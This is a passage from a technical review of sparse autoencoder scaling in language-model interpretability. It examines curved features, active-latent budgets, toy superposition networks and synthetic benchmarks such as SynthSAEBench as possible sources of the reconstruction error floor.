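The result changed when the points could also vary in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, which is more realistic because a real feature can be present weakly or strongly. The autoencoders then stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The same happened with JumpReLU autoencoders. A curve that stops falling this early acts like a very large $\beta$, so the feature uses only a few latents and the rest are available for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath regard this as probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime.

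Their check on real dictionaries also found little sign of massive tiling. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional feature, many would point in nearly the same direction as a neighbour. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, only between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, and in the dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours never fired in 250 million tokens. They leave the question open because they know neither the true feature frequencies nor the shapes of real features.

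Later evidence suggests that real dictionaries use more latents per curved feature than the neat solution requires. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of dictionary on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with 64, 128 or 256 active latents. For each of several concepts whose activations form curves or surfaces, such as days of the week, colours, temperatures and years, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept growing well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions that the curve or surface occupies.

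In dilution, many partly redundant latents together represent a curve, and each responds to a stretch of it. Most dictionaries had two kinds of latents for calendar years: some fired every ten years, for a particular last digit, and others fired for a particular decade. Allowing more latents to be active does not cure dilution. In artificial data with 48 known shapes, dictionaries represented each shape most compactly with about 4 active latents, and when more were active, redundant latents fired together.

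Dilution raises the number of latents per common feature, which can be harmful in the allocation model. But Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how that number grows with dictionary width. A feature that takes 30 latents at every width only slows discovery by a constant factor, but one that takes a third of all new latents changes the scaling law and would put dictionaries in the harmful regime.

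Curvature could also leave an error that shrinks slowly as the dictionary gets wider. The active latents for one token can only reconstruct a point within a flat subspace, and a curved surface bends away from any flat patch. To test how much this matters, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents and widths from 256 to 4,096 on 150 artificial surfaces, varying dimension and curvature independently. The dictionaries reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. Among surfaces with at least 7 dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the differences in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature mattered more for the error left at 4,096 latents, where it explained 51% of the differences and dimension explained 23%.

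For real activations, they used 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Only three layers in each model have dictionaries at enough widths to fit a floor. In both models, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher fitted floors. This is modest support, because three layers would match a given order by chance one time in six. The dictionaries also received different amounts of training at different widths, which can bend a scaling curve by itself.

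Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the remaining error would persist at unlimited width, and there is reason to doubt that it would. A curved surface departs from a flat patch by a distance proportional to the square of the patch's size, so the squared error is proportional to the fourth power. If a dictionary can keep dividing a $d$-dimensional surface into smaller patches, curvature slows the decline in error but doesn't stop it. The error then falls as $N^{-4/d}$, the same rate that Brill uses for ReLU networks. For a 16-dimensional surface, halving the error takes 16 times as many latents.

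### A fixed number of active latents

A budget of $k$ active latents cuts off a different tail, the many weak features within a single token. Features beyond the strongest $k$ stay in the error however wide the dictionary is.

Suppose that $m$ features are active on a token, with perpendicular directions, and that squared strength falls in inverse proportion to rank. The best reconstruction keeps the top $k$ and loses the share

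$$\frac{H_m - H_k}{H_m}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots + \tfrac1n .$$

With 1,000 active features and $k = 50$, this is $(7.49 - 4.50)/7.49$, or about 40%. With $k = 100$ it is 31%, and with $k = 200$ it is 21%. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a published study. They depend strongly on how quickly strength falls. If squared strength fell with the square of rank, the 50 strongest features would leave about 1%.

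The formula does not include the width of the dictionary, so adding latents does not reduce the error as long as each latent stands for one feature. A single latent for two features that occur together can get around this limit, because one active latent then replaces two. But 10,000 features have about 50 million possible pairs, and a latent for every pair would at best double the number of features that can be represented with the same number of active latents. Each pair latent would also fix the ratio between the strengths of its two features, which varies from token to token. Covering larger combinations leads towards a dictionary with one latent for every possible activation, which would be useless.

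In the example with strengths falling inversely with rank, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 cuts the lost share of variance from 46% to 27%. The fitted floor for GPT-4 fell much less over the same range, from 0.20 to 0.18. A mix in which 20 strong features hold 80% of the variance and 1,000 equally weak ones share the other 20% fits better, with a loss of 19.8% at $k = 32$ and 17.8% at $k = 128$. These values were chosen to fit the GPT-4 floor, so the match shows only that a budget limit could produce it. A thousand equally weak features active on every token would also be hard to distinguish from a dense component that is not made of features.

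### Telling the possible sources apart

A dense component and the encoder's mistakes are the other main candidates for a constant error. They respond differently from a power-law tail when researchers change the width, the number of active latents or the amount of training data:

| Source of error | More latents | More active latents | More training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-law tail of rare features | Falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ | Little change once the learned features fit in the budget | Falls until every latent has found a feature |
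| Common curved features | Falls as $N^{-\beta}$, or stops falling early | Falls, and vanishes once the latents span the feature's dimensions | Little change |
| Weak features beyond the budget | Almost no change | Falls | No change |
| Dense component, such as noise | Falls extremely slowly | Falls gradually | No change |
| Encoder mistakes | No change, or rises if similar latents multiply | Could go either way | Falls if the encoder was undertrained, then stops |

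Noise is the best-tested explanation, because Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on pure noise and found that extra width barely reduced the error. If noise causes the error floor in the GPT-4 fit, the floor should fall only gradually as $k$ increases, and it does.

The regression that Engels and colleagues used to predict the error from the activation cannot separate a tail of features from noise, because it counts both as linear error. Their nonlinear error, the part the regression cannot predict, is more informative. At the middle layers of Gemma 2, it depended on the number of active latents and hardly on dictionary width, whereas a tail of rare features would produce the reverse. Weak features left out by the limit on active latents would produce the observed pattern, but so would some kinds of encoder mistake.

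Better encoders can separate those two because they change neither the width nor the budget. The five-step encoder described earlier removed only about 11% of an ordinary TopK dictionary's error on Pythia-160M. But that experiment used 4,096 latents, so error from missing features could easily have hidden a floor, and nobody has reported the same comparison at a million latents.

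## Whether synthetic data with power-law features reproduces the error

The true features of real activations are unknown, so nobody can directly check how much of a dictionary's error comes from missed features. Researchers therefore build artificial data whose features and frequencies they know. Power-law features produce a slowly falling error in small networks, and dictionaries trained on artificial features often reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features. But an error floor has appeared only where researchers added noise, and features with random directions don't reproduce the pattern of predictable error found in real activations.

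Researchers have run two kinds of experiments, which measure different things. In one, they train a small network to store power-law features and measure the network's loss. In the other, they generate activations from a known list of features and train a dictionary on them.

### Toy networks that store power-law features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, adapted the toy model that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. The input $x$ has $n$ entries, one per feature. Feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 2. The network compresses the input to $m$ numbers and tries to rebuild it:

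$$h = W^\top x, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - x \rVert_2^2 .$$

Row $i$ of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. The largest experiments had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, with an average of one feature present per input.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks a network's weights. With ordinary weight decay, the network stores a limited number of common features and drops the rest, which they call weak superposition. A reversed version pushes every row of $W$ towards length 1, so the network stores all the features in overlapping directions, which they call strong superposition.

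Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the dropped features. If the network stores the $r$ most common ones, then

$$L \approx \tfrac{4}{3} \sum_{i>r} p_i ,$$

where $\tfrac{4}{3}$ is the mean squared strength of a feature that is present. The measured losses were slightly higher, because the networks did not pick exactly the most common features. When $\alpha$ is above 1, $n$ is much larger than $m$, and the network stores about one feature per dimension, the loss falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. This is the formula for the share of feature occurrences that a dictionary misses, with the network's dimensions in place of latents. When Liu and colleagues made frequencies fall exponentially or linearly with rank instead, the loss did not follow a power law.

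Under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, for all three feature-frequency distributions. The fitted exponents were 1.01 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 for a power law with $\alpha = 1.2$, and 0.89 for linear frequencies. Doubling $m$ therefore roughly halves the loss. Under weak superposition with $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling $m$ reduces the loss by only 13%.

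The $1/m$ law comes from geometry. The network has not dropped any features, so the remaining error is interference between them. If only feature $j$ is present, the output for feature $i$ still receives an amount proportional to the overlap of their directions, $W_i \cdot W_j$, and this enters the loss squared. When there are many more than $m$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, some pairs must have a cosine of at least about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in magnitude, which gives a squared overlap of about $1/m$. With 1,000 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.03 and the squared overlap is about 0.001.

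Liu and colleagues found that the exponent was close to the larger of 1 and $2(\alpha-1)$, so it rises above 1 when feature frequencies are unequal enough that $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5. They observed this rule in experiments but did not derive it. Their explanation is that only about $m^2/2$ features can have nearly perpendicular directions, and that the rarest features overlap much more with each other. If this held for concepts in a real model with 4,096 dimensions and a billion features, fewer than 1% of the features would be well separated.

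To compare the toy networks with real models, Liu and colleagues examined four open families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and its row in the model's output matrix as its direction. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$, as it does under strong superposition. The models' next-token loss fitted

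$$L = \frac{C}{m^{0.91}} + L_0 ,$$

with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent.

The agreement with an exponent of 1 is decent evidence for strong superposition, but not a sharp test. Larger models also have more layers, which lower the loss in ways that the toy network does not represent. The fit also includes a constant $L_0$ for each model family and test dataset, and changing such a constant changes the fitted exponent, as it does in fits of dictionary error. Liu and colleagues attribute $L_0$ to the inherent unpredictability of language, which would make it unrelated to missing features.

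Under weak superposition, the network discards rare features before they reach the activation $h$, so a dictionary with one latent per stored feature could reconstruct $h$ perfectly. The tail would consist only of features the model does not represent. Under strong superposition, every feature that is present contributes to $h$, so a dictionary with fewer latents than features leaves a tail of rare features in its error. With $\alpha = 1.2$ and 10,240 features, a perfect dictionary of 1,024 latents would miss about 10% of feature occurrences.

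Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in the strong regime. If so, the models' activations should contain many rare features that dictionaries could miss, which supports the idea behind Olah's version of dark matter. However, the direct evidence concerns tens of thousands of tokens in the output matrix, not concepts in the middle layers where researchers usually train dictionaries.

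### A benchmark with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard synthetic dataset for testing dictionaries. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and each activation is the exact sum of the features present, 34 on average, plus a constant vector. Feature frequencies follow a Zipfian rule with exponent 0.5, scaled to run from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. A pure power law with that exponent, starting at 0.4, would fall only to 0.003 at the last rank, so the scaled curve falls faster than its exponent suggests.

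The dataset also imitates relations between features. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if its more general parent, such as "dog", is present. Features with the same parent, such as two breeds of dog, never occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of dictionary on 200 million samples. Each had only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

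None of these dictionaries detected the features accurately. F1 measures this accuracy by combining precision (how often the feature is present when its latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present), and a perfect detector scores 1. The best type, a Matryoshka dictionary, reached about 0.88. It has nested groups of latents, each trained to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages the smallest group to represent the most general features. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained with the correct answers, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

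The activations therefore contain nearly all the information a linear classifier needs to detect these features, but the dictionaries do not extract it. Noise and curved features cannot be the reason, because the dataset has neither. The remaining possible causes are the dictionaries' training method and the 12,288 features they have no room for.

When a dictionary has too few latents, the ones it learns can be less accurate. Suppose the "dog" feature always has strength 4, and the "barking" feature has strength 1 and is present on half of the tokens about dogs. The dictionary has a latent for dog but none for barking. If the dog latent points exactly along the dog direction, the mean squared error on those tokens is 0.5. If it tilts to include half a unit of barking, the error is 0.25 on every token. The tilt improves reconstruction, but the latent no longer matches the model's feature.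 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this mixing. When they strengthened the correlations between features, most dictionaries explained more of the variance but detected the features slightly less well.

Peng and colleagues explain why mixing features has limits. Suppose a tiny vocabulary has to describe the view from a window, which usually includes a tree beside a sidewalk. One word for "sidewalk with tree" would save space, but describing a tree alone would then take a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words are better if the tree and sidewalk appear apart often enough. Their proof that small dictionaries recover the most common features needs a similar condition.

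Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested a variation of the benchmark in which the strength of each feature varied more from sample to sample. With the widest spread, F1 and explained variance fell for every type of dictionary, because a weak occurrence of one feature looks much like interference from others.

The benchmark reproduces several patterns from real models. For example, Matryoshka dictionaries score well despite poor reconstruction both on the benchmark and on SAEBench, a collection of tests for dictionaries trained on language models. This is evidence that the artificial data is realistic, but SAEBench is noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its tests and found that two should not be used. At some settings, scores on those two tests got worse as a dictionary trained for longer.

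### Why the benchmark does not test the rarest features

The benchmark's rarest feature occurs about once in 2,000 samples, so the training data contains about 100,000 examples of it. In a real training run of 40 billion tokens, a feature that occurs once per billion tokens appears only about 40 times. SynthSAEBench can therefore show the effect of giving a dictionary too few latents, but not too few examples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also multiplied all the frequencies by a common factor, but they never changed the exponent.

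Rare features can also be slow to learn when examples are plentiful. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) analyses a feature that is present on a share $\rho$ of inputs. The average update to its latent's direction shrinks in proportion to $\rho$, because the latent receives updates only when it is active. Adam, the most common training algorithm, divides each update by its typical size. This compensates for part of the difference and leaves a factor of about $\sqrt{\rho}$. With $K$ features and frequency exponent $\alpha$, the most common feature is then learned at least

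$$K^{\alpha/2}$$

times as fast as the rarest, in a simplified setting where the dictionary already knows which features are present. With an exponent of 1, that is 128 times for 16,384 features and 4,000 times for 16 million.

The paper proposes a training method that rescales the updates to remove this imbalance. It tests the method on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one per feature, and scores the rarest quarter of the features separately. According to the paper, the method improves the learning of rare features. If the same holds for language models, some of the tail in a dictionary's error comes from the training algorithm, and better training could remove it without more latents or text.

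### Better reconstruction with worse features

Matching pursuit dictionaries reconstructed the benchmark's activations best, but they recovered its features poorly. Like gradient pursuit, matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder, $r_0 = x$. At each step it finds the latent whose direction $d$ has the largest dot product with the remainder and subtracts that latent's contribution:

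$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d^\top r_t)\, d .$$

After $k$ steps, whatever is left is the reconstruction error.

This procedure can lower the error by using latents whose features are absent from the activation. If the remainder is an arbitrary vector in 768 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 random directions has a cosine of about 0.14 with it, so subtracting that match removes about 2% of the remainder's squared length. In 256 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.25 and removes about 6%. Each additional step therefore lowers the error, and lowers it more when the features are more crowded.

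Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this pattern when they varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, matching pursuit dictionaries explained more of the variance and the other dictionaries explained less, but the matching pursuit latents matched the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit fits the interference between features rather than the features themselves.

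This matters for real models because a better search over latents is an obvious way to try to reduce the remaining error. Gradient pursuit slightly lowered the error of Gemma Scope dictionaries, but on real activations nobody can check whether it chose the right latents.

### Which settings made dictionaries miss almost everything

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is the best-known synthetic study in which dictionaries reconstruct activations well but fail to recover the underlying features. Its artificial activations had 100 dimensions, and each was a sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. The dictionaries' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

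The study used two frequency distributions, and the results depend on both the distribution and the type of dictionary:

| Feature frequencies | Type of dictionary | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 67% | Almost none |
| All equal | TopK | Not given | 99.9% |
| Long-tailed | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 71% | 7 to 9% |
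| Long-tailed | TopK | About 71% | 43% |

The near-total failure occurred where all features were equally common, so a tail of rare features cannot have caused it. The paper suggests that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active latents per token leaves training less room to settle on other solutions. In the long-tailed setting, all four types recovered mainly the most common features.

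The long tail in this study is not a power law either. Feature probabilities are distributed log-uniformly between about one in 16 samples and one in 316,000, so frequency falls exponentially with rank. Rare features account for a much smaller share of all occurrences than they would under Zipf's law.

A short calculation shows that the rare features the TopK dictionary missed cannot explain most of its error. Under this distribution, the most common 43% of features account for about 98.6% of all feature occurrences. If the dictionary recovered roughly those features, the ones it missed could account for only 1 or 2% of the variance, but it left 29% unexplained.

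Crowding probably explains much of the rest. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, has a rule of thumb that identifying $k$ active features out of $n$ takes about $2k \ln(n/k)$ dimensions. For 20 features out of 3,200 that is about 200 dimensions, twice what the artificial activations have, so even an encoder that knew every feature direction would often pick the wrong ones. SynthSAEBench needs about 420 dimensions by the same rule and has 768. The study chose 32 latents per dimension to match common practice, but it had one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one active latent for every 14 in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 160 active.

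The study also ran its four types of dictionary on SynthSAEBench, where the data is less crowded, and found a milder version of the same result. With 20 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and its latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the true features they should match. BatchTopK explained 80%, with an average similarity of 0.32. Allowing 100 active latents raised the average similarity to 0.83 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

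The paper also looked for the same mismatch in real activations. It trained JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B whose decoder directions had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting points. These dictionaries explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for unrestricted dictionaries. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length outside its starting direction. With BatchTopK dictionaries, tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced the explained variance to 69%, and freezing the directions at random values reduced it to 43%. Learning the directions clearly improves reconstruction, but reconstruction can be fairly good even when the directions are inaccurate.

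### Varying the frequency exponent

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied the Zipf exponent directly in *Beyond SAEs*. Each of their artificial activations has 768 dimensions and about 60 active features, drawn from a list of 3,072 to 12,288 random directions. They used exponents of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 for each list size, giving 16 settings. They generated a million activations per setting and compared six existing types of dictionary with a new one.

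The existing dictionaries recovered features well when the list was short and the frequencies were similar. Recovery fell sharply as the list grew and as the exponent rose. A long tail was not necessary for failure, however. With equal frequencies, TopK dictionaries gave these results:

| Number of features | Average similarity to true directions | Variance explained | Variance explained after a better search |
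|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 | 0.98 | 81% | 92% |
| About 6,000 | 0.81 | 65% | 70% |
| About 9,000 | 0.23 | 40% | 43% |
| About 12,000 | 0.18 | 40% | 42% |

For the last column, Choi and colleagues kept each dictionary's directions fixed and computed the best latent values for each activation separately. This helped a lot where the directions were accurate but very little where they were wrong. So searching for better latent values after training cannot repair a badly learned dictionary, which may be another reason gradient pursuit helped so little on Gemma Scope.

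Their own method also searches during training. For each activation, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the latent values, using an L1 penalty to keep most of them at zero. It then recomputes the non-zero values without the penalty to remove shrinkage before updating the directions. A further penalty discourages latents that fire together from having similar directions. The method recovered the features and their strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including the longest list with an exponent of 1.

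When activations are exact sparse sums of features, a Zipfian tail does not by itself make the error irreducible. The activations contained enough information to recover the features, so the failure came from the standard encoder and its training. Nelson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their five-step encoder, which removed almost all the error on synthetic data but only about a tenth of the error on Pythia-160M.

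This seems to contradict the matching pursuit result, where a more powerful encoder recovered features worse. The number of latents may explain the difference. Nearly perfect recovery is possible only if the dictionary has at least one latent per feature, while the SynthSAEBench dictionaries had one for every four. When many features have no latent, a powerful encoder can use the existing latents to imitate the missing features. This explanation is a guess, because matching pursuit also differs from the other method in that it never revises an earlier choice and has no sparsity penalty. Dictionaries for large language models are probably closer to the SynthSAEBench case.

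The tail in these experiments is also mild. If 60 features are still active on average with 12,288 features and an exponent of 1, the rarest one occurs about once in 2,000 samples, or roughly 500 times in the training data. On activations from real vision and language models, separate training runs of the new method agreed more closely than the average for the six other types, by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for latent values. This suggests that its latents are more reliable, but agreement between runs does not measure the remaining error.

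### Reproducing the predictable part of the error

Engels and colleagues had found that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error in Gemma Scope dictionaries, and that the rest, the nonlinear error, stays flat as the dictionaries widen. They used synthetic data to investigate what kind of data would produce this pattern.

They first built artificial activations from the reconstructions of a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which has about 16,000 latents with 68 active per token. Each artificial activation is an exact sum of known directions, with realistic strengths and combinations. They then removed some of the latents to imitate narrower dictionaries, added Gaussian noise to the artificial activations to imitate a dense component, and added Gaussian noise to the dictionary's output to imitate its mistakes.

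The synthetic results resembled the real ones. The nonlinear error was a flat line, and its height depended on the noise in the dictionary's output. The gap between this line and the level where the total error flattened out depended on the noise in the activations. Across noise levels, the estimated dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimated dictionary mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output.

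This experiment shows that the regression can separate the two kinds of error when both exist. It does not show why real dictionaries have a flat nonlinear error, because Engels and colleagues built in the flatness by adding the same amount of output noise at every simulated width. A trained dictionary might make fewer or more mistakes as it widens. They also did not train a new dictionary on the synthetic data, so the experiment leaves out every error that comes from training.

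In their other dataset, each activation was a sum of about 100 features out of 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, with a power-law distribution. They again removed features to imitate narrower dictionaries and ran the same regression. Even without added noise, the nonlinear error varied with the number of missing features. The variance explained by the remaining features and the linear prediction together traced a parabola, lowest when an intermediate number of features was missing.

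With 25 random directions per dimension, the missing and learned features spread almost exactly evenly over the same dimensions, which explains the parabola. As shown earlier, if the missing features hold a share $\mu$ of the variance, the regression leaves $\mu(1-\mu)$ unexplained. This is zero when nothing or everything is missing and reaches 25% when half the variance is missing.

The power law is probably not the problem. Latents in Gemma dictionaries also fire at very unequal rates, so the data built from a real dictionary had a heavy tail too. The clearest difference between the two datasets is in the feature directions. Engels and colleagues suspect that random vectors lack the structure of real latents, and that this structure would let missing features occupy dimensions that the learned ones use less.

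Liu and colleagues' toy networks suggest one way such a structure could arise. The researchers propose that the rarest features crowd into a narrow range of directions, where they overlap heavily with each other but only slightly with the common features. A linear function could then pick out the rare features as a group, even though a dictionary would struggle to tell them apart. Running the regression on activations from a trained toy network would test this, but neither group has reported doing so.

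### Real and synthetic error compared

The table lists the main observations about the error in real models and the closest synthetic result for each.

| Observation on real models | With power-law synthetic data | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls slowly as the dictionary widens | Partly reproduced | Under weak superposition, a toy network's loss falls as a small power of its own width; the formula for dictionaries is the same, but these studies did not train dictionaries of many widths to check it |
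| Error approaches a floor | Only with added noise | Engels and colleagues found a floor when they added noise; power-law features alone give a slowly falling curve in theory |
| A linear function predicts much of the error, and the rest stays flat | Reproduced with a real dictionary's directions, not with random ones | Engels and colleagues' two datasets, without training new dictionaries |
| Firing rates fall with rank and drop faster at the rare end | Not tested | No study listed here ranks the latents learned from synthetic data by how often they fire |
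| Predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the activation | Not tested | Generated activations have no language model behind them |

The most important open question is whether synthetic data reproduces the error floor. Gao and colleagues showed that dictionaries barely improve with width on pure Gaussian noise, and Choi and colleagues showed that a good method recovers power-law features from data without noise. Real activations may contain both power-law features and noise. An informative experiment would train dictionaries of many widths on power-law features plus a dense component of known size, then check whether the fitted floor matches that size. If the fit also gave a floor without the dense component, the floor in the GPT-4 measurements would be much weaker evidence of noise.

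Researchers could easily test what causes the bend in the frequency curve by generating features whose frequencies follow an exact power law, training a dictionary on them, and ranking its latents by how often they fire. If the curve still bent at the rare end, the cause would be the dictionary or its training, not the features. The *Sanity Checks* results suggest a bend is likely, because most latents in its long-tailed setting matched no feature and so would not fire at the features' rates.

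The splice loss gap is harder to reproduce because it requires a model that uses the activations. Chanin had the same problem with two SAEBench tests, since one needs real text for a language model to describe and the other needs a real model to intervene on. A toy network like Liu and colleagues' could stand in for a real model, since it has an internal activation and an output. Researchers could train a dictionary on $h$, feed the reconstruction to the network's output layer, and measure how much the loss rises as the reconstruction omits more rare features.
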